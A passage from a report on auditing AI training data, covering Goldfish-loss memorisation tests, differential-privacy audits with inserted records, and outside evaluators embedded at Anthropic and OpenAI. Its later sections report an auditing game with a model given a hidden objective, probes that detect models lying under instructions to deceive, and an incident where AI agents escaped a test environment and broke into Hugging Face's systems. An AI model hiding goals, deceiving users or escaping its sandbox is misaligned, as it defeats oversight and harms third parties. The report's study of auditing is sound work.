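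Here *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, *G*ᵢ is 1 if that token counts and 0 if the software skips it, and |*G*| is the number of tokens that count. Apertus skipped about one token in fifty. The model still uses the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them.

The software has to skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, or the model would learn on one reading what it missed on another. It therefore chooses which tokens to skip using a hash of the 50 tokens up to that point. A hash is a fixed rule that turns text into a number that looks random. A model reciting 500 tokens of a passage has to guess about ten of them, and one wrong guess can lead its output away from the original. If the output returned to the original after every wrong guess, it would still score about 0.98, so a score of 0.18 means that it never starts to match the passage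 or soon diverges from it.

The Goldfish loss fails when the corpus contains slightly different copies of a text. Of the 10,672 passages tested, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all of them came from much-copied works such as the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems. Websites break the lines of these works in different places, which changes the preceding tokens and therefore which tokens the software skips. The model can then learn from one copy the tokens skipped in another. *Train Once, Answer All* reports a more extreme case, in which a small model completed 74.4% of the sequences in one experiment word for word, although none of them had appeared in its training data in that form. A novelist whose book circulates in several pirated formats would get less protection from the Goldfish loss than one whose book appears in a single version.

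### What might explain the result

Smaller experiments support the developers' explanation. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages that appeared 128 times in its training data, while models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) tested the method on models of 70 billion and 405 billion parameters as they trained further on Wikipedia articles. Exact reproduction fell to about the level for articles left out of that training. However, that version skipped half of all tokens, compared with 2% in Apertus.

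These experiments don't show how much the Goldfish loss contributed in Apertus itself. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the two methods on 83 billion tokens, where 128 copies of a passage are about 180 times as concentrated as in Apertus's 15 trillion. Dilution and forgetting both reduced memorisation in Hubble, so a 70-billion-parameter model trained without the Goldfish loss might also have reproduced little of the Gutenberg text. To find out, the developers would have had to train such a model, and the main run had already taken about 6 million hours of processor time.

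One result conflicts with the Hubble findings. Among the 5% of passages that Apertus reproduced best, those from the first set scored higher than those from the second, although the second came later in training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suggest that models may memorize early texts more strongly but caution that the two sets may differ in difficulty. The larger model may also have been trained on fewer copies of the second set.

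Outsiders can settle some of this because the developers released versions of the models saved during training. For example, an auditor could test a version saved just after the first set ended. If it already scored at the baseline, the 6 trillion tokens that followed could not be the reason. Auditors can also try other prompts, or check whether an inserted passage appears elsewhere in the corpus. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a search index that covers 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens and can find approximate matches. Auditors can't use the released models to measure how Apertus would have turned out without the insertions.

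### What insertion costs in quality

*Train Once, Answer All* provides the best measurement of that cost. It suggests that few open developers run such experiments because they may fear harming the model. The study retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens while running ten experiments at once, including tests of memorisation, contamination and poisoning. The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. The comparison model started from the same parameters and was trained on the same data in the same order, apart from those changes.

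The altered model scored 55.15% on 10,000 questions held out from the experiments, and the comparison model scored 55.51%, a difference of 36 questions. Each score has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the difference may well be due to chance. The altered model was also very slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 2.6100 against 2.6088.

The test was a little less tough than the 1.8% makes it look, because about 1.5 billion of the changed tokens were ordinary text that the researchers swapped in for other ordinary text from the same corpus. Unusual material made up closer to 1% of the data. That is still roughly seventy times the share of inserted passages in Apertus, which is reassuring for a developer that wants to insert only a few thousand texts.

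Model size is a more serious limitation. The largest model in the study had 2.7 billion parameters, and the study compared scores only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The effects of the inserted texts generally grew with model size, so a dose that is harmless for a small model may not be harmless for a very large one. The Apertus developers report that training ran smoothly, without major jumps in the loss, but that doesn't rule out a small drop in quality.

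A developer that inserts texts for several purposes also risks one set affecting the results of another. *Train Once, Answer All* proposes a check for this before the main training run. The researchers took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data for one experiment, and measured whether the outcomes of the others changed. They found no sign of interference among their ten experiments, although the check doesn't suit the one on word-for-word completion. Benchmarks did interfere with each other. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, so a developer that inserts questions from one can't safely treat the other as uncontaminated.

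### Why Apertus could release so much

The Apertus developers had little to lose commercially by releasing the inserted passages. According to the OSAI Index, which rates the openness of AI models, Apertus was developed at Swiss public universities. The developers trained it on a national supercomputer. They had already decided to publish the code that rebuilds the training data, so releasing the passages could not reveal any secrets about the corpus.

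They also wanted to show that a large model could respect the wishes of copyright holders. They removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies collected before the opt-out. This removed about 8% of the English tokens. A low memorisation score also supports their case. In slides from May, Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, lists "no memorisation" beside compliance with the EU's AI Act. That overstates the result, because the model did reproduce 22 passages. A commercial developer would have to commit to publishing its own result before knowing whether it was worth advertising.

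### Held-out text from fully open models

Auditors can sometimes get a fair comparison from an open release without inserted passages, as Duan and colleagues and Maini and colleagues did with Pythia's set-aside texts. Another way is to use text left over from training. The Allen Institute shuffled OLMo 2's 3.9 trillion training tokens beforehand, so if a training run stops early, the unused tokens are a random sample of the collection. *Train Once, Answer All* stopped training its model after 210 billion tokens and drew a validation set of 200 million from the roughly 3.6 trillion left over. The institute's own model of the same size trained on about 4 trillion tokens, enough to use up the whole collection, so its auditors have no unused tokens to compare against.

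A randomly held-out part of the corpus covers every kind of text in it, and holding it out barely lowers the model's quality. But most of the texts used in training appear only once or a few times, and membership tests work poorly on those. With inserted passages, a developer can choose the number of copies and doesn't have to publish real training material that it may have no right to distribute.

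There are still few open releases with inserted texts. They include Hubble and the models from *Train Once, Answer All*, since the researchers published their changes to the data. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, was trained on 17 trillion tokens and kept the Goldfish loss. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that the method "disables verbatim memorization" of sequences longer than 50 tokens. The first version's results don't support a claim that strong, because 50 is only the average distance between skipped tokens and the method fails on copies that differ slightly. The summary doesn't mention inserted passages, so it is unclear whether the new corpus contains any.

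## Privacy audits that insert records into training

The Apertus tests measured how much text a model reproduces. A developer that trains on emails or medical notes may want to make the stronger promise that nobody who studies the finished model could learn much about any single record. Differential privacy expresses that promise as a number, and auditors can test that number by inserting some records into training and holding out others.

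### What the number means

Training involves chance, because the software draws the data in random order and may add random noise. The same corpus can therefore produce many different models. Let *D* be a corpus and *D′* the same corpus with one record added or removed. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible finished models:

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*) + δ

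Here δ is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose *S* contains all the models that would complete a certain patient's diagnosis correctly. If ε is 0, including the patient's record in the corpus makes no difference to the probability that training produces such a model. If ε is 1, training is at most about 2.7 times as likely to produce one with the record as without it, and if ε is 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times. The US Census Bureau used the same definition to protect the 2020 census.

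The usual way to train a model privately is DP-SGD. At each step, the software works out how each record would change the model's parameters, caps the size of that change and adds random noise to the total. A mathematical proof then gives an upper bound on ε. The proof holds only if the software does all of this correctly. As *UniAud* (2025) points out, a mistake in the sampling, the capping or the noise can leave records less protected than the developer believes.

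An audit gives a lower bound on ε. If a developer claims that ε is at most 2 and an audit shows that it is at least 3, the proof or the software must be wrong. An audit that shows ε is at least 0.5 doesn't confirm the claim, since a better audit might have found a higher bound.

### One training run and many coin flips

Early audits trained a model hundreds of times, with and without a particular record, to see how often the results differed. Nobody will do that with a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to get the evidence from a single run by randomising many records at once:

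1. The developer chooses a set of records and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. The developer trains the model once, on the inserted records and the rest of the corpus.
3. The auditor scores every record in the set, for example by how well the model predicts it.
4. The auditor guesses that the highest-scoring records went in and the lowest-scoring ones stayed out, and can decline to guess about the others.
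5. The auditor checks the guesses against the assignment record and counts the correct ones.

For simplicity, this explanation assumes that δ is 0. Before the auditor sees the model, the odds that a record was included are even. Under differential privacy, seeing the model can change those odds by at most a factor of e^ε, so the chance that any guess is right is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Because the developer decided whether to include each record by an independent coin flip, this limit holds for each guess even if the auditor knows how the others turned out. The number of correct guesses is therefore no higher on average, and no more likely to reach any given total, than the number of heads from the same number of tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability.

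Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. Setting e^ε/(1 + e^ε) equal to 0.9 gives e^ε = 9, so ε is about 2.2. But some of those guesses may have been lucky. If ε were 1.6 or lower, the auditor would get 90 or more right at most about 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6. If the developer had claimed an ε of 1, it would have to explain the discrepancy.

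The number of guesses also limits what an audit can establish. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 show only that ε is at least about 3.5, so they couldn't refute a claim that ε is 4. With 10,000 guesses, 98.2% of them correct, the lower bound rises to 3.87.

Steinke and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures. They randomised 5,000 training examples.

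| Claimed limit on ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Best possible rate of correct guesses | Lower bound from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 3.5 |

These are good results for one training run, but the auditors had unusually strong access. They could see the model after every training step, and they inserted artificial parameter updates instead of pictures. When they could insert only pictures and examine only the finished model, the bounds became much looser as they added ordinary training data. This second setup is closer to auditing a language model, where the inserted records are a tiny part of the corpus.

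Some of the gap comes from the method itself. In an idealised simulation with 100,000 records and a proven limit of 4.38 on ε, the best audit got 1,439 of 1,510 guesses right, which showed only that ε was at least 2.675. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) works out when one-run audits can succeed, treating the coin flips as a message sent over a noisy line. Its method detected privacy violations in deliberately flawed software, and finding such flaws is perhaps the most practical use for these audits.

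Steinke and colleagues also tried several values for the number of guesses and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this weakens the stated confidence. An outside auditor could avoid the problem by submitting guesses before the developer publishes the assignment record.

The insertions had a cost too. With a claimed ε of 8, the classifier's accuracy was 76% with the audit and 78% without it.

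### Which records to insert

A single ordinary document has so little effect on a model that auditors look for records the model is especially likely to memorise. This is fair to the developer because ε limits the effect of every possible record, including the most unusual.

*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs for the inserted records. Each record was an ordinary piece of text followed by a secret, usually a single token. The simplest design picked the secret at random. The others used either one of the rarest tokens in the data, a token unlikely to follow the one before it, or a new token that the researchers added to the model's vocabulary and used nowhere else. The researchers inserted these records while fine-tuning ten small models on a set of conversations.

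The table gives the percentage of inserted records that the auditor detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. In the first two rows, the training loss included only the model's prediction of the secret. In the last two, it included every token, as in a language model's initial training.

| Model and training | Random token | Rare token | Unlikely pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, secret only | 4.2 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 49.6 |
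| Llama 3.2 1B, secret only | 44.2 | 49.6 | 52.4 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, every token | 0.8 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, every token | 1.6 | 4.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |

The paper's headline result, a rise from 4.2% to 49.6%, comes from one of the models on which the new tokens helped most. On Llama 3.2, the new tokens did worse than random ones. The unlikely pairs beat random tokens in all four rows. An auditor who can't test designs in advance might do best to insert several kinds of record.

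Panda and colleagues then audited GPT-2, an older and smaller model, after private fine-tuning with a proven ε of 4. They made 1,000 records, inserted half and made 100 guesses about which had been inserted. Across four set-ups, the new tokens gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.97 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.09 for random tokens. But training had used each inserted record about 100 times. The lower bound was zero when training used each record about once, and also when the training loss included every token. Large language models are usually trained under both conditions, so the audit that worked on GPT-2 might well detect nothing in a commercial model's main training run.

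A new token is also something no customer would type. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used records that look more like the private data. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on about 466,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and used a version of the same model to generate emails that Enron staff might have written. They varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely words. At 0.8, the model wrote a sensible note about delayed propane deliveries, while at 3 it produced mostly gibberish in several scripts.

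For each design, the researchers made 6,000 records, inserted a random 3,000 and held out the rest. The high-temperature emails were the easiest to identify as training data. With ten copies of each inserted, emails generated at a temperature of 2 could be perfectly distinguished from the held-out ones. Emails generated at 0.8 to 1.5 were better for testing whether the model would complete a text from its opening. Strings of random tokens worked less well than the invented emails unless the researchers inserted 30 copies, apparently because the fine-tuning method trains only a small set of added parameters and so had little capacity for text so unlike what the model had already learned.

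The choice of record could determine whether a developer notices a problem. In one test on the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the researchers used DP-SGD with so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically worthless. Only the invented emails revealed leakage above the researchers' threshold, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. A developer using any of the older designs might have concluded that the noise was sufficient.

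Mitchell and colleagues advise developers to insert the records in the training run for the final model. The audit then measures the model that people will use, and the developer doesn't have to pay for a second run. But ten copies of 3,000 emails replaced 6.4% of the training data, and many copies of the high-temperature emails made the model worse at predicting real ones. The researchers suggest that a commercial developer might insert fewer, which would make the audit weaker. A developer that can afford a second run could put the insertions in a twin model and release the clean one. The experiments cover only fine-tuning, so they don't show how many copies a corpus of trillions of tokens would need.

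Invented emails also suit outside audits because the developer can publish them. Real customer emails would match the training data better, but releasing them with an assignment record would cause the leak the audit is meant to prevent.

The best design also depends on what the developer releases. Some companies fine-tune a model on private data and share only the artificial text it writes. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) found that very unusual records work poorly in this case because they have little influence on that text. Mitchell and colleagues partly overcame this problem by training a second model on 100,000 artificial emails and auditing that model. With ten copies of each record, they detected 32.7% of the emails written at a temperature of 2 and 2.4% of the random strings, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With three copies, they detected only 2.4% of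 the emails.

Even a well-chosen record can give different results in different runs. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) inserted emails containing four-digit codes while fine-tuning Qwen3 1.7B. Records that appeared twice left a clear trace when the data also contained other records with up to 64 copies, but left none when every inserted record appeared only twice. The model could memorise a record placed late in training more strongly than one placed early with many more copies. It also learned little about a code that already appeared in the prompt, because it could copy the answer.

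An assignment record that lists only which texts went into training is therefore not enough to interpret the result. The auditor would also want to know when each copy appeared, what surrounded it and what else the developer inserted. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend repeating an audit with different timings and sets of records. Repetition is practical for a cheap fine-tuning run but not for the main training run of a large model.

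### What developers publish

The clearest example of a private language model is VaultGemma, which Google trained from the start with DP-SGD. In *VaultGemma* (2025), Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues call it the largest open-weight model trained that way, although it has only 1 billion parameters. The report describes the training and gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, but it mentions no inserted records or assignment record.

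In the report's memorisation test, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some of its training text. That is encouraging, but an extraction test can miss the leaks that ε is supposed to limit. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the texts a model reproduced and those a membership test could identify.

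Inserted records would have allowed a more direct check. If ε is at most 2, an auditor who makes 1,000 guesses should get at most about 881 right on average, and would reach 900 less than 5% of the time, so a count above 900 would have been strong evidence of a mistake. Without inserted records, outsiders have to trust Google about the software and the data.

The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about a hundred sequences, so an ε of 2 for each sequence puts little limit on an auditor's ability to tell that the book was in the corpus. Google's data could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a short text that appears in seven sequences, the limit on ε is roughly 14, which allows the probability of a training outcome to differ by a factor of more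 than a million with and without the text. A company that publishes only the figure 2 could easily mislead readers.

There are few models to compare VaultGemma with. Rossi and colleagues wanted to audit a language model trained privately from the start, but found no suitable open one and fine-tuned their own. Private training also lowers performance. VaultGemma answered 51.8% of the ARC-Easy science questions correctly, compared with 71.3% for the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. On a set of trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2% and Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. Google compares VaultGemma's overall ability to that of models from about five years earlier.

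Some developers have inserted records into the training data of ordinary models, for which they claim no ε. Google's 2023 report on PaLM 2 includes tests of whether the model could recover the inserted records. Panda and colleagues argue that such reports underestimate the risk because the developers used random tokens, while attackers look for whatever is easiest to extract. If a developer published its inserted and held-out records, critics could apply better membership tests to them, though nobody could add better records after training.

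### Identifiers already in the corpus

An auditor can test a model that is already trained by using random strings in place of inserted records, as Rossi and colleagues do. These strings include file fingerprints, cryptocurrency addresses and the long serial numbers in Java programs. The software that produced each string could just as easily have produced a different one, so the auditor puts newly generated alternatives into the same surrounding text and checks which version the model assigns the highest probability.

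The auditor isn't limited to one alternative for each string. With *c* candidates, of which one is real, the chance of ranking the real one first is at most:

e^ε / (*c* − 1 + e^ε)

With two candidates, this is the same limit as in the one-run audit. A correct answer is stronger evidence when there are more candidates. If an auditor ranks the real string first 100 times out of 100, they can conclude that ε is at least about 3.5 with two candidates, or at least about 6.9 with 32. This ε limits the effect of replacing a record, which can be up to twice the effect of adding or removing one, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the ε a developer usually claims.

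Rossi and colleagues tested this on small Pythia models, which they fine-tuned with differential privacy for 20 passes over 197 identifiers from computer code. Sets of 8 or 32 candidates gave clearly better lower bounds than pairs when the true limit on ε was large. When the limit was small, smaller sets did better, because it is hard to pick the right string out of 32 if training on it barely changed the model. Twenty passes over a tiny dataset are much easier to detect than one pass over a large corpus, so the experiment shows that the method works but not what it would find in a commercial model.

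The researchers also used the strings to test whether a model had trained on a particular dataset. They took 100 identifiers from each of several parts of the Pile and of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, and generated 127 alternatives for each identifier. In all 31 tests on data the models had trained on, the result would have occurred by chance less than 1% of the time. None of the seven tests on data the models hadn't seen gave a significant result, but seven tests are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, especially for use in court.

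One result is also hard to explain. On text from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, each membership test scored between 0.50 and 0.51 for the largest Pythia model, no better than guessing. Yet when a classifier combined the tests, the evidence of training looked overwhelming. The classifier may have detected a faint signal that the separate tests missed, or some small difference between the real strings and the generated ones. Running the combined test on unseen Stack Exchange text alone would have helped to rule out the second explanation, but the researchers did not do this.

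Such differences are the method's main weakness. When the researchers deliberately generated strings in a slightly wrong format, for example with the wrong mix of capital and small letters, the method flagged models that had not been trained on the data. An auditor also has to discard strings that only look random, such as "0123456789".

Rossi and colleagues extended the method to GSM8K, which contains no such strings, by changing the numbers in each arithmetic problem and recalculating the answer. It worked on a model they had fine-tuned on 100 of the problems. But people chose the original numbers, perhaps because they divide neatly, and a model might favor them for that reason even if it had not been trained on the problem.

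To audit ε, the auditor must also know which identifiers were in the corpus. Rossi and colleagues could look them up because the Pile is public. VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens include code and web pages, so they almost certainly contain thousands of suitable strings, but Google hasn't published the corpus. An auditor could guess that a popular code repository was included, but a wrong guess would make the model look more private than it is.

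Google could solve this by publishing a list of identifiers from the corpus. Searching a corpus of trillions of tokens for them takes about a week on one large server, according to Rossi and colleagues, and the developer wouldn't have to change the training data. But the list would reveal more than an ordinary assignment record. Anyone could type a file fingerprint into a search engine and find the page it came from, and a few thousand fingerprints would give competitors and copyright holders a good sample of the developer's sources.

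## What AI companies show outside evaluators

A company that won't publish its training data may still show some of it to a few outsiders under contract. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators mainly assess whether a model could be dangerous, and the published terms contain little about training data.

### Does training data help an auditor?

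One experiment suggests that access to a model's weights (its parameters) and training data might help auditors find flaws. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which auditors look for a flaw planted in a model. The flaw was a hidden objective, an aim that the model pursued without disclosing it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to the API, the interface customers use to send prompts and receive replies, did not.

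Like text inserted for a memorisation test, the planted objective gave the researchers a known answer to check the auditors' findings against.

The result doesn't show how much the training data contributed, since the successful team also had the weights. Suppose a model has learned to steer people towards one brand of painkiller. An auditor could search the training data for documents that praise the brand, or use the weights to study the model's internal calculations while it answers questions about headaches. Either method might be enough to discover the bias. To measure how much each kind of access helps, researchers would need several teams with only the data and several with only the weights, because one team may be better than another.

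An assignment record would probably not have helped the team that failed, because it covers only the texts a developer chose to disclose. A developer that wanted to hide an objective would not list the documents used to train the model to pursue it.

### What more access buys

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access more systematically. They varied how much of a model's internal workings an auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power the auditor had. They call the queries "data", which is easy to misread as training data. They did not test access to training data and left that to later studies.

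Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network that the researchers trained to do one job. The number of parameters in the probe stood for computing power. The researchers set three jobs:

- **Estimating a fairness gap.** The probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, as when a hiring tool favours men. The researchers trained 1,650 small yes-or-no models for this.
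- **Spotting a switched answer.** The probe asked a small model about one input, and a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different one.
- **Detecting a lie.** The probe judged replies from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A reply was a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right.

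At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of its calculation, starting with the layer nearest the output. The table shows how much each resource helped.

| Job and measure | More queries | More access | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
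| Fairness gap (average error) | Cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cut the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Switched answers (AUC) | Helped up to about 100 per model | Added about 0.19 in total | Rarely helped |
| Lies (AUC) | Added 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | First hidden layer added 0.13, later ones 0.01 or less each | Added at most 0.035 |

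A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone, and more answers make the estimate more precise. When the answers were switched, a probe that saw only a yes or a no had an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, however many queries it made. The internal calculations helped because they still contained some information about the input that had produced them.

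In detecting lies, extra queries could partly make up for a lack of access to a model's internals. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90, close to the 0.92 of a probe given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A probe given 3,000 transcripts and a hidden layer scored 0.98. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that refuses to expose a model's internals could bargain with auditors by offering more queries instead. However, it is hard to know in advance how many queries would be enough, because results vary between models. With only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma 27B but 0.78 on Mistral 24B.

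The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With the most access and the most transcripts, they scored 0.99 on the kind they were trained on but averaged 0.67 on others, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user has stated a harmful purpose. Training on more transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse on these other kinds, perhaps because they learned details specific to one kind of lie. The paper's contour charts, which compare combinations of resources, also overstate what an auditor could achieve, because they show the best of 64 runs for each combination, chosen by its score on the test examples, and an auditor wouldn't know which of the 64 probes to trust.

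The switched-answer job closely resembles a problem in audits that use inserted text. If a developer computes the memorisation scores itself instead of exposing token probabilities, an auditor who receives only a final score would struggle to tell whether it belongs to the text she asked about. The same problem applies to language models, although the exact figures don't, because the models in the experiment had just five inputs.

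### The argument over black-box access

Researchers already disagreed about the minimum access an audit needs. Goyal and colleagues cite two papers from 2024. Cen and Alur treat black-box access (prompts and replies only) as a necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues argue that it is insufficient for rigorous audits. These positions are compatible, since an auditor can need black-box access and more. Other researchers hold that the right level depends on the question, and the three jobs support this view, since black-box access was nearly enough for the fairness gap but useless for switched answers.

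Testing for memorisation requires an intermediate level of access. An auditor can catch a model reproducing a page of a novel by reading only its replies, and membership tests need token probabilities but not hidden layers or weights. A company could therefore support this kind of audit while giving outsiders much less access than they would need to search for a hidden objective.

Some companies are reluctant to give even ordinary API access. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders have used it to extract training data, train imitations of a model and work out some of its characteristics.

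### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is still using a model internally, and many depend on the company's own procedures. Apollo, which evaluates models itself, cites an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

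METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on that incident. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the inquiry. Goyal and colleagues call it the only external investigation and note that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved.

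In September, after Anthropic had promised to bring in independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of their terms.

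| Arrangement | Access to training data | Who can redact | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Unclear; Anthropic promises "deep access" to information it can't publish | Anthropic | METR |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transcripts from training runs; no mention of the corpus | OpenAI can request redactions | Transluce, but only about released models |
| Hugging Face inquiry | Probably none; the subject was how the agents behaved | OpenAI | METR |

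Anthropic considers some information too commercially sensitive to publish, and gives training information as an example. Its solution is for outside evaluators to examine such information and report their conclusions. They could examine the training corpus this way, but the best-known result of METR's work at the company drew on other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment for the work.

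The report also shows how redaction works in practice. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, and METR published its main ones freely. But Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

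METR has still been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of a later report. It judged that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that depends on a company for access might soften its criticism, so these reviews are some evidence that the arrangement can produce honest findings.

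OpenAI's programme is narrower. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". From early December, its staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, some of OpenAI's internal safety tests and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce can report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

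Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. One of their questions is whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, which would be hard to answer without seeing some of the training material. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work.

One news report suggests wider access. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a short item credited to Chinese state television's finance channel, lists training data and source code among the things OpenAI's assessors may view. Transluce's own terms, which are better evidence of what Transluce can see, mention neither. They do include transcripts of how a model behaved during training runs. Those could help an auditor see what behaviour the training rewarded, but they wouldn't show whether a particular novel was in the training data.

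Critics have focused on how far the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, that there are no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise.

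OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include a period for fixing problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable for a security hole, which criminals could exploit. It fits memorisation less well, because a company can block certain outputs but can't easily remove a passage from a finished model.

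An embedded team could be especially useful for checking assignment records, because other outsiders have to rely on the developer's account of them. Evaluators inside the company could make the random choices themselves, confirm that the software added the right texts, and compare the published record with the files. Researchers everywhere could then use the record without relying on evidence they can't see. The evaluators would need access to the training data while the company was preparing it. Most current evaluations begin later than that, and Transluce's terms don't include such access.

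### Sending the code to the data

Evaluators can also analyse data without reading it. In remote analysis, the company keeps the data on its own computers and gives the auditor a description of it, often with invented records in the same format. The auditor writes a program and tests it on the invented records. The company checks the program, runs it on the real data and reviews the result before releasing it. Medical researchers analyse patient records in secure environments on a similar principle. This appeals to AI companies because an outsider can get an answer without copying anything the company regards as a trade secret.

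Suppose the novelist's auditor wants to know how many 50-word passages from her book occur in a corpus. The program would search for each passage and return one number, the total found. An evaluator could count leaked test questions the same way.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops open-source software for this purpose, has tried the approach in two settings. One project was for the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content online. It let outside researchers use company data, without ever holding it, to study recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see next. The other project, with the UK AI Safety Institute, explored how a government tester could evaluate a company's AI model without revealing its test questions to the company or gaining access to the model itself.

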